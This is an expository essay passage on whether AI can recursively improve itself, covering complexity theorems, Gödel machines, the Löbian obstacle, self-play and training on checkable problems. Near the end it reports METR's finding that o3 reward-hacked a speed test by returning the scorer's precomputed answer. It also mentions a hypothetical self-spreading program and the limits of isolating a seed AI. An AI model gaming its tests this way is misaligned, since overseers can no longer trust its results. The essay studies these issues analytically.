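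Prices also depend on competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach that level can briefly charge extra, until its rivals catch up. If so, the early fall is partly a fall in profits and supports Hanson's view that leads don't last. One reader pointed out that investors have also been covering AI companies' losses, which keeps prices below the real cost.

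Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate a fixed income buys only 1.7 times as much each year, compared with Hall's 3.3. Zhu's result differs from Roodman's partly because Roodman followed the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu compared list prices across all models and adjusted for capability. Roodman's method is closer to what Hall had in mind, because Hall's researchers could have chosen the cheapest AI that did the job.

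But Zhu also found signs that some benchmark questions had leaked into newer models' training data, which would make those models look better than they are. Without six suspect benchmarks, the measured gain in capability fell by about half under two of three statistical methods. The data showed no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but they included too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman's result.

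*The Price of Progress* (2025) comes closest to Hall's calculation because it separates software from hardware. It puts the total fall in price at five- to tenfold a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold. Hall had allowed 1.8-fold for software. Roodman and Bye found that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing power, which implies that the cost of computing power has fallen about 1.5-fold a year. Together, software and hardware would then improve about 4.5-fold a year.

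That estimate is rough, since it combines two studies that both rely on benchmarks, but it suggests that Hall's upper bound was too low. The industry seems to have exceeded it while people were still doing much of the research, probably because software improved faster than he assumed. The industry also had far more money than 30,000 salaries would provide. However, the companies responsible bought their chips and sold their models, so Hall's advice to trade seems sounder than his upper bound.

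By the same figures, an AI company differs from Engelbart's team. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.5-fold, software accounts for about 70% of the progress, counted in doublings, and an AI company can work on software itself. If one company produces a fifth of the industry's software progress, it makes about 14% of all the progress it relies on, far more than the 1% in Yudkowsky's example. If its AI made its researchers 50% more productive, its overall progress would speed up by about 7%. That would be a useful lead, but to pull far ahead of the market, the company would have to do most of the industry's research itself.

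## Whether a program can produce something more complex than itself

Hall and Hanson accepted that a seed AI might work and doubted only that it would get far ahead. A mathematical argument would rule out seed AI altogether. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had built a simulated world, however simple, in which programs make themselves more intelligent. The programs had to work out for themselves how to improve, so he excluded artificial evolution, in which an outside test picks the winners, and simulations that give the programs hints.

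He listed arguments on both sides. The first argument against was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the claim covers every program. If a more intelligent program must also be more complex, the claim implies that no program can write one more intelligent than itself.

### The measure and the theorem

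Von Neumann warned that his ideas about machines building more complicated machines would stay vague until somebody defined complication. Mathematicians supplied one definition in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of something, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of pi also have very low complexity, though they look random. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out.

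Suppose a program f takes an input x and produces an output f(x). The theorem behind Mahoney's claim is:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

Here c is a small constant that doesn't depend on f or x. The bound holds because one program for f(x) consists of the shortest program for f, the shortest program for x, and an instruction to run the first on the output of the second. The shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than that.

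Now suppose that a program rewrites itself n times and receives nothing from outside. Anyone who has the original program can reproduce the final version by running the same process and stopping after n rewrites. The only extra information they need is the number n, which takes slightly more than log₂ n bits to write in a form that a computer can read without ambiguity. A standard encoding gives these limits:

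| Number of rewrites | Most complexity gained, apart from the constant |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 bits |
| 1 million | 30 bits |
| 1 billion | 41 bits |
| 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 283 bits |

A billion-bit (125-megabyte) program could therefore gain about 30 bits from a million rewrites, enough to store a nine-digit number. Mahoney later proved a version of this result himself, and Yampolskiy took it to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

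### Legg's theorem about predictors

This limit matters only if intelligent programs have to be complex. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that in one sense they do. He considered programs with unlimited time, memory and data that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess what comes next. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

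Legg's proof uses Hall's trick of a program that runs a predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction, so its output sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, yet the predictor can never learn it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself. Legg also proved that a complexity only slightly above n is enough.

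Mahoney took this to mean that an agent can't predict, and so can't understand, a system more complex than itself. A program therefore couldn't predict how a more complex successor would behave. It would have to make many altered copies, some of them worse, and test which did well. He concluded that self-improvement must proceed by experiment, much as evolution does. This didn't reassure him, because he could imagine a program that understood software well enough to break into computers and spread altered copies of itself, some of them better at breaking in.

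Mahoney's reading of the theorem is too strong, because the theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. Legg's example is a program that always guesses 0, which will eventually be right about any sequence that begins with a random string, however long, and continues with 0s forever. Similarly, an engineer can predict that a bridge will stand without predicting how every molecule in it will move.

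The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn would also take too long to compute in practice. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 100th symbol, that allows about 10^30 steps, which would take 40,000 years on a computer that carried out a billion billion steps a second. The small predictor would be impractically slow too, so good predictors may still be difficult to build, but more because of the time they need to run than because of their complexity.

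Mahoney's conclusion about experiment has better support. Legg himself expected the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because they would be too complicated to analyse. He also proved that, above some level of complexity, nobody can use a given consistent set of axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns everything up to that level. He put this limit at around 1,000 bits, which is tiny for a program. But a self-improving AI could often manage with a much more modest proof, for example that a rewritten routine gives the same answers as the old one in less time.

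### Serial numbers and a billion PCs

A week after Mahoney's post, Peter de Blanc pointed out on SL4 that the claim is false as stated. He imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. There is no limit to the number of descendants it can have, and they all differ. But only a finite number of machines can be as simple as the first one or simpler, because there are only so many short programs. Eventually a descendant must be more complex than the first machine. The earliest such descendant is also more complex than the machine that built it, since that machine was no more complex than the first.

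This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a small gain each time. De Blanc's machines gain complexity about as fast as a closed system can. A model number of around a million takes about 20 bits to write, and gaining 1,000 bits would take about 2^1,000 generations. The last machine would be no better at anything than the first, so his example shows that complexity can grow without any improvement.

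Thomas McCabe replied two days later that de Blanc was correct but had missed the point. He stated the theorem in its proper form, with the constant, and said it had no great significance for AGI because complexity "isn't really what we care about". A billion PCs are not enormously more complex than one, but they can do far more. If they are identical, describing them all takes only a description of one and the number a billion, which is about 30 bits. Salamon and Bostrom saw copying as one of software's main advantages, and it adds almost nothing to algorithmic complexity.

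McCabe also thought the issue was moot, because the input to any real machine is hugely complex. A novel of half a million characters contains about a million bits if it compresses to two bits per character. By storing one novel, the program in the earlier example could gain more than 30,000 times as much complexity as it could from a million rewrites, though it wouldn't necessarily become more intelligent.

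### Yudkowsky's non sequitur

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (November 2008) is the longest reply from the period. He accepted that a closed system can't increase its algorithmic complexity, at least without a source of true randomness. (Strictly, it can, by the few bits shown in the table.) But he thought people found the argument persuasive mainly because the word "complexity" makes them picture a huge machine full of gears.

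The mathematical meaning of complexity is very different, because it measures the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose the laws of physics can be written in 500 bits. A program of about that length could then compute the whole history of the universe, so the universe would have a complexity of only about 500 bits. The Earth alone would be far more complex, because a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where to find it. Similarly, if a program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints out the winner of some competition between them, the winner can't be more complex than the program, however intricate it is. A few million random changes to the winner would make it much more complex, but would probably also kill it.

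Yudkowsky then asked what could connect complexity with intelligence. The best candidate he found was the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all programs, and one that solves it for every program up to a certain size must itself be at least roughly that complex. Yudkowsky rightly called it a non sequitur to conclude from this that a program can solve more problems by becoming more complex. A program could become arbitrarily complex by storing random bits and be no better at mathematics. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

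In his main example, somebody writes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Life evolves there, develops science and spreads between galaxies, until the universe is full of minds far beyond ours. By definition, the whole civilization has a complexity of at most about 400 bits, much less than the programmer's brain, but it would be far better at mathematics than the programmer. If so, a simple system can produce great intelligence without outside information.

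He also argued that such a system would learn little mathematics from observing the world. With unlimited memory, it could work through every experience it might possibly have, along with its own reactions, so it could learn as much from imagining a proof as from seeing one. This is true only with unlimited resources. A real AI would learn calculus much faster from a textbook than by imagining every possible book.

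Yudkowsky conceded that a sealed mind has limits. For example, it shouldn't be able to work out the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before stopping, though people almost certainly can't either.

### Running time

The 400-bit civilization is possible because algorithmic complexity depends only on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run. A short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. It would be much simpler than a modern chess program, but it would need many billions of years to choose its first move. Much of what people would want from a self-improving AI is the same answers in a reasonable time, and the theorem doesn't limit that kind of improvement.

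DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than the best existing chess program. The network it trained contains millions of numbers, but anyone with the training program and the starting point of its random-number generator could in principle reproduce them. Training therefore added almost nothing to AlphaZero's algorithmic complexity, although it greatly improved its play. This was weak self-improvement, since the learning procedure stayed the same, but the complexity argument would also rule out weak self-improvement.

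*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses the apparent paradox that a program can't increase information by merely transforming data it already has. The paper traces the paradox partly to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the data at once. It proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding anything that observer could only treat as random.

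### Mahoney's attempt at a definition

On 14 September 2008 Mahoney told SL4 that he had drafted a paper with a rigorous definition of RSI and had written a "rather trivial" program that met it. The discussion that followed is in the thread *A model of RSI*. Yampolskiy describes a later version of the paper, dated 2010, in which the definition has four parts:

1. A goal is a rule that gives every possible output a score.
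2. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising when it gets more time, and never falls.
3. One program improves on another, roughly speaking, if both have the same goal and it scores higher in the same time.
4. A program is recursively self-improving if it can write a program that improves on it, which can write a better one in turn, and so on forever.

This definition is clear but far too easy to satisfy. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible. One program multiplies its time limit by 10 and prints the result, and it can also write a copy of itself that multiplies by 11. That copy can write one that multiplies by 12, and so on. The first program is recursively self-improving by this definition, though it is hardly more interesting than de Blanc's machine.

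A list member who signed as Denis raised a more basic objection the next day. He argued that there is no substantial difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. A computer stores both in the same memory, and when a program changes its own code, a fixed machine is still following fixed rules. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. A short program can solve it by keeping a list of remaining moves. Someone who watched only the list might mistake it for a program that kept changing, but the program that writes the list stays the same.

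Mahoney agreed that "we can't distinguish between code and data". He admitted that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that would do better with more time. Szegedy had raised a similar objection to Goertzel's grades of self-modification in 2002. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, since one can describe a strong self-improver as a fixed machine working on changing data. Yudkowsky's distinction is still useful in practice, because a system that gets better at finding improvements will find them sooner, whether the part that changed counts as code or as data.

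Mahoney then tried to define RSI by example. He would count books on how to write books, software that helps people design software or faster computers, and genetic engineering for larger brains, but not machine learning, education, evolution, culture or economic growth. He suggested that true RSI uses only information available at the start, and that whoever makes the improvements knows the goal and can test for progress towards it.

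His examples don't fit this rule very well. Chip designers learn a lot from testing chips, and people who write books about writing learn from readers. The rule would also exclude most of the proposed seed AIs. Goertzel wanted his to learn from thousands of people in virtual worlds, and Yudkowsky's would have started with help from its programmers. Mahoney had made the complexity theorem relevant by defining RSI as a process in a closed system.

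In October, Denis made the more promising suggestion that a program improves itself when it finds ways to solve problems with less time and memory. Unlike algorithmic complexity, this definition includes running time. He added that a method for solving every possible problem would be impossibly slow, so the program would have to concentrate on the much smaller range of problems that actually arise.

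### Wang's model

A decade later, Wenyi Wang, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, tried to formalize RSI in terms of speed. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) starts with a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs from the set with fixed probabilities. The system runs one program at a time. If that program generates one with a better score, the system switches to it, and otherwise it tries again. A program's score is the average number of tries needed to get from it to the best program in the set.

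One of Wang's examples has four programs. The third generates all four with equal probability, so finding the best one using the third program alone would take four tries on average. But the third sometimes generates the second program first, and the second generates the best one 75% of the time. Switching to the second program whenever it turns up cuts the average to about 2.7 tries. Finding a better searcher before finding the best program is a small version of recursive self-improvement.

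Wang then simulated sets of up to about a million randomly generated programs. The average number of tries grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling of the set added about the same few tries. Picking at random from a set of a million would take about a million tries.

Wang acknowledges a major limitation of these results. The system has to know every program's score in advance, and calculating the scores takes longer than checking every program in the set. The simulation therefore shows only how fast self-improvement could be if a perfect guide were already available. Wang suggests judging each program by its performance on test tasks instead, but leaves open whether the method would still work with noisy or biased scores.

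The model also does not require complexity to increase, because the best program is in the set from the beginning and the system only has to find it. One could say the same of any self-improving AI, since every program it might become already exists as a mathematical possibility.

### Later versions of the argument

People have kept making this argument, sometimes without the theorem. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper, which describes the possibility of RSI as unproven, gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. The mistake is to confuse what a program can do now with what it can eventually do. By the same reasoning, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it. Yudkowsky had mocked this kind of argument in 2008 by comparing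 it to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

In 2023 a Twitter user, Anton, combined the complexity theorem with a definition of intelligence as the ability to predict the world. He argued that predicting more of the world's complexity requires a more complex predictor, so a program can't write a better predictor than itself. A LessWrong post, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, replies that a worse predictor can easily be more complex, because its complexity includes all the particular ways it goes wrong. A commenter gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measurements of the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another is simpler and predicts better, because it stores only the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates the curve.

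Another commenter defended Anton by suggesting that he meant the *shortest* program at each level of ability. Anything better would then have to be longer, and the first program couldn't write one much longer than itself. That is right, but people hardly ever write the shortest possible program, and a seed AI wouldn't be the shortest either, so it could become far better without becoming more complex.

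A more careful version of the argument concerns language models that train on their own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a model that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, and does so perfectly, is the same model again. Any change comes from errors or selection, and counts as an improvement only by some independent standard. They accept the theorems on algorithmic information but describe them as an upper limit that doesn't determine what a program with limited resources can achieve within it.

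They also consider how much outside data would correct a model's errors. In their simplest case, each generation trains on a mixture of its predecessor's output and outside data, and removes a share of the remaining error equal to the share of outside data. If the shares are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations, and the error continues to shrink towards zero. If they are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half the error is never removed. The share of outside data can therefore shrink towards zero and still eliminate the error, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. An earlier version of Zenil's argument, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarizes, required either a supply of outside data that never runs out or a system that builds and tests explicit models.

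That survey also describes a more optimistic paper by the AI researcher Tom Schaul, who argued that an agent in a closed system could master any skill if it had broad enough experience, enough capacity, and informative feedback aimed at the right target. His argument is compatible with the complexity theorem because a skill, such as AlphaZero's chess, can be very hard to acquire without being algorithmically complex.

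Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, prove that a system with a fixed starting state and fixed rules can't generate a history that contains irreducible new information. They observe that physical systems are fixed in this sense, and that connecting a finite number of them doesn't remove the limit. If that is right, the limit also applies to human civilization, which still invented writing, calculus and computers. The limit therefore gives little reason to think that machines can't improve as far as people have.

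### What the theorem rules out

A program that receives nothing from outside can't learn facts that its code doesn't already imply, however many times it redesigns itself. It could discover new theorems, but it couldn't work out the combination of a particular safe. This could be a serious handicap. In his June 2008 post, Mahoney estimated that about 10 million bits of genetic information produce a human brain that can learn a billion bits. On those figures, about 99% of the information in an educated adult's brain came from outside. The whole genome holds hundreds of times more than 10 million bits, though much of it has no known function.

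An AI sealed off today would have an advantage over a sealed-off baby, because its makers could first train it on much of what people have written. But it would learn nothing about later events, and it couldn't run experiments to settle questions that its training data didn't answer.

Combined with Legg's theorem, the limit also caps the complexity up to which a sealed program can learn *every* sequence. For a billion-bit program, that cap can't be much above a billion bits, even after a million rewrites. But the program probably starts far below the cap, just as Yudkowsky's 500-state machine would get nowhere near solving the halting problem for machines of its own size. Almost all the improvement anyone would care about could therefore take place below it.

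Yampolskiy lists as an open question whether RSI could happen in an isolated system, and notes that the answer matters for safety. The theorem gives part of the answer. Isolation would keep an AI from learning new facts about the world, but the AI could still find faster algorithms and become better at mathematics and programming. Isolating a seed AI as a precaution therefore might not stop it from improving.

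## Whether a program can tell that a change to itself is an improvement

The complexity theorem allows a program to improve a great deal, but the program still has to recognise an improvement when it finds one. In a second argument in his June 2008 post, Mahoney said that an agent able to test reliably for a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". If so, a self-improving AI could make altered copies of itself but couldn't reliably tell which were more intelligent.

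A tester does not generally need to be as capable as what it tests. A coach with a stopwatch can tell which of two runners is faster without being able to outrun either of them. But the coach relies on an existing measuring tool, and Mahoney pointed out that none exists for intelligence far above our own. For example, nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. IQ scores compare people with the rest of the population, and on the usual scale only about one person in 76 billion would score that high. That is roughly nine times the number of people alive, so nobody could check that the test worked.

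### The parent as judge

Mahoney had already ruled out selection by an outside test, so the parent needed "sole authority" to decide which of its offspring were fit.

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on AI risk at Oxford, had offered the list a simple model of self-improvement. In the exchange that Mahoney quotes, Armstrong claimed that very simple agents could improve themselves without evolution, and that people had approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He conceded a "big hole" between the two claims. Nobody had shown that an agent at or above the human level could improve itself in this way, and he thought the only way to find out was to try it.

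Mahoney accepted neither claim. He described Armstrong's agents as artificially crippled. They could regain what their designer had taken away but never surpass the original, and even that recovery would count only if they could tell for themselves that the handicap was gone. The suggested tests of superhuman intelligence included winning an election and making a blockbuster film. A large crowd judges both, and Mahoney thought a crowd is more intelligent than any of its members. He asked how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than its own collective intelligence.

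That question assumes what he was trying to show, that a judge must be cleverer than whoever it judges. But a cinema audience can tell that it enjoyed a film its members could never have made, even together.

### Duels and hard puzzles

Mahoney then tried to meet his own challenge with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One was to find the two 1,000-digit prime numbers whose product is a given number, which anyone can check by multiplying. Others were to prove a theorem, to write a smaller program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia, and to win at chess.

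In the chess version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. Mahoney saw two flaws in this. A random change might produce a copy that ignores the rules and, for instance, kills its opponent after losing its queen. The agents would also be unable to improve further once they had worked out perfect play.

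He also objected to puzzles that keep getting bigger, although these would not run out. He wrote that there are "no provably hard problems", and that people think factoring is hard only because many have tried it and failed. An agent that solves such a problem has therefore shown only that it is slightly better than those people. Many instances of a supposedly hard problem are also easy. For example, finding numbers in a list that add up to zero can be very difficult, but it is easy if the list contains both 1 and −1. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

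Mahoney's claim about provably hard problems is too strong. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, so agents that had exhausted ordinary chess could move to a bigger board. Mahoney was right that nobody had proved any problem with easily checked answers to be hard. But his factoring example counts against his conclusion, because anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and create a problem that, as far as anyone knows, they have no feasible way to solve.

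In Mahoney's last proposal, the parent and its altered child set problems for each other. He thought that the winner would be slightly more intelligent on average, but that this wouldn't be enough. Most random changes make the child worse, and he doubted that the contest was reliable enough to reject those children. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* suggests a similar method for testing AI systems. The participants write the questions and earn rewards for those that separate their abilities, so the test needs no outside judge.

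Playing a child program against its parent can reliably pick out improvements, even if a single game is a poor test, provided the games are quick enough to repeat many times. Suppose one child in a hundred is better than its parent and wins 55% of their games, while the other 99 are worse and win 45%. If a single game decides whether a child replaces its parent, about 80 worse children will do so for every better one. If the child must instead win at least 55% of 400 games, a better child passes about half the time and a worse one about once in 30,000 attempts. The better children that pass then outnumber the worse ones by more than a hundred to one.

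### A machine that waits for proof

Small risks add up when a program changes itself many times. If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of doing serious damage, a program that rewrites itself a thousand times has only a 37% chance of avoiding such damage. One way to avoid this is for the program to make only changes it can prove are improvements.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, explains how it would work:

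1. Programmers give the machine an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe what each hardware instruction does, the machine's own initial code, whatever is known about its surroundings, its rewards and costs, and its goal. The goal might be to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.
2. While the problem-solver does its job, a second program searches for proofs. It tries out many short programs that build proofs from the axioms, using a few instructions that cannot add an invalid step.
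3. The search is for a proof that switching to some particular new program now would serve the goal better than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
4. When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the new program, which may rewrite everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber proved that any change made in this way is "globally optimal". Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the value of keeping it already includes any better rewrite that the search might find later. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, the machine couldn't prove that it should switch now. Similarly, someone who buys a house only when she can prove that buying it beats looking further has already allowed for the houses she hasn't seen.

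The result is weaker than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. The house is the best choice only given how she searches, and someone with a better estate agent might have found a better one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It assumes that the axioms don't contradict one another, and the proofs are useful only if the axioms are also true. If the axioms left out the fact that chips can overheat, the machine might prove that it should run its chips at twice their normal speed.

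In theory, though, the Gödel machine comes close to what Mahoney asked for. It evaluates its own successors without predicting their exact performance, because it has to prove only which of two programs is better. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search. It might be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the short time the rewrite takes.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

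The machine divides its search time among the possible proof-building programs and gives longer ones much less, so it has the same difficulty as Solomonoff's method. With ten possible instructions, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about three years to find a 20-instruction program that needs a million steps to build its proof. Finding a 30-instruction program would take about 32 billion years.

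Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in the sense that the slowdown is a fixed factor, which doesn't increase as the proofs get harder. He criticised Hutter's algorithm because its fixed factors are typically far larger than 10^1000 and the algorithm can't change them. A Gödel machine could rewrite its search to make the factor smaller, but it would have to find the first proof with its original search.

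Many useful changes would also be very hard to prove useful. To prove that a new way of forming concepts will make a robot more successful over ten years, a program would need axioms about the robot's surroundings that nobody knows how to write. Developers usually adopt such changes because they worked in experiments.

Some improvements can't be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine would have to ignore any improvement whose benefit was unprovable for this reason. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, isn't worried by this, because he thinks people can't do much about such improvements either. *Goedel Machines* makes a similar reply about proofs that exist but are hard to find. This reasoning isn't convincing, because people improve programs all the time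 without proving anything, by trying a change and keeping it if it seems to help. The axioms of a Gödel machine include probability theory, so it could perhaps run an experiment and then prove that the change would probably help, but most of the evidence would come from the experiment.

### Trusting a successor

A successor will make further changes of its own, so a machine that approves a successor also has to trust the successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper. The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward version ran into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

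Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. To build a faster successor with the same rule and axioms, it needs a general guarantee that whatever those axioms prove is true, because it can't foresee everything the successor will prove.

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent system can't provide this guarantee about itself. His theorem, as stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), is that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. A program with the general guarantee could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

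The program can, however, approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting sequence, in which each agent can prove less than the one that built it. For example, suppose level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher level adds the assumption that everything the level below it proves is true. A program at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98, and so on until the sequence reaches level 0 after a hundred rewrites.

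This is less serious than it sounds. The programmers could start at level one billion, since writing a bigger number takes very little extra code, and if ordinary arithmetic is sound, so are all the levels above it. The number of rewrites would still be finite, but far larger than anyone would need. Successors could also become faster and better informed even as their levels drop, because the statements that only a higher level can prove have little to do with engineering.

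A theorem by Samuel Alexander is close to a rigorous version of Mahoney's argument. His paper *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* rates an agent's intelligence by the ordinals it knows how to describe. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, and describing larger ones takes increasingly powerful reasoning. If a parent knows its child's code and knows that the child is never wrong, it can combine all the ordinals the child can describe into a larger one, so the parent is more intelligent than the child by this measure. Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

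The evidence seems weak, because the measure ignores speed and the parent has to be certain that its child never makes a mistake. An employer doesn't need that certainty to hire a scientist who knows far more than she does.

Several researchers have looked for ways around the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For a machine that modifies itself, this might mean protecting some of its code from being rewritten. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove their surroundings are well behaved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning about knowledge and belief so that the obstacle doesn't arise.

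A simpler solution may be to give up certainty. Armstrong, who had argued with Mahoney in 2008, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, built on this and proved, under certain assumptions, that some agents would have no reason to change how they make decisions. But they were dissatisfied with the proof because it relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. The proof also concerns agents that have no reason to change, so it does little to show whether an agent could recognise a better agent.

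The Löbian obstacle is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that a self-improving AI will stay safe. It is much less of a problem for building a seed AI, which could improve itself without such a guarantee.

### What no automatic judge can do

Today's self-modifying programs mostly rely on tests to judge changes. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but doesn't use its proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no automatic judge can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

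In the simplest case, a good program outputs 1 and a bad program doesn't. The proof that no judge can always tell them apart adapts the argument Hall and Legg used about predictors. A program runs a copy of the judge on itself, then outputs 0 if the judge accepts it and 1 if the judge rejects it, so the judge is wrong either way. A judge that decides partly at random has the same problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Keeping the judge's code secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

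The theorem applies to checkers that must be right about every possible program. A checker could still be right about nearly every program that anyone would actually write, and it can reject any program it can't verify. A Gödel machine does this. Moser and colleagues show that any checker of this kind will miss infinitely many real improvements, though it can still find many others.

The problem disappears if programs must answer within a fixed number of steps and there are finitely many candidates, since the judge can then run them all. The program that contains a copy of the judge now fails, because it can't finish running the judge in time.

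But such a judge can make the right decision in every round and still do harm overall. Suppose that a program can solve ten problems, but none within the test's time limit. Each new version solves one more of them in time but loses the ability to solve another. After five rounds, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, so the judge has approved every change, but the program can now solve only five of the ten problems. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

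### Self-play

DeepMind's Go programs provided the first impressive evidence that something like Mahoney's duel could work. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, had learned from expert human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

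AlphaGo Zero also avoided the flaws that Mahoney had found. A fixed program enforced the rules, so no player could cheat, and the changes to the network weren't random. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used its network to search many possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to choose those moves without a search. A program can therefore improve on its initial judgement by using more computation, and then learn from the result. This answers Mahoney's claim that a judge must already be as good as whatever it is looking for.

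A program that learns by playing against itself can still have undiscovered weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program that had learned from millions of games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily.

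### Problems with checkable answers

Go is only one skill, but developers have since used a similar method to train general language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes training a model on problems in mathematics and programming by rewarding it for correct answers. A simple program compared each mathematical answer with the known one or ran the model's code. Nobody showed the model how to reason during this training. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

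DeepSeek's model worked on problems that people had chosen. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model set its own. For instance, it might write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output without running the program. A computer then ran the program to check the answer. The model got no reward for setting a task that it always or never solved. For other tasks, the reward was higher the more often it failed, which encouraged it to set problems that it could only just solve.

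This answers much of Mahoney's objection that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. The model only had to find problems that were hard for it at the time, rather than hard in general, and it could measure that by counting its own failures.

Mahoney's worry about cheating has proved more justified. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the AI evaluator METR (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead of computing it. A program that used such a test to select its successors could end up selecting the ones that were best at cheating.

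### Proofs that nobody could find

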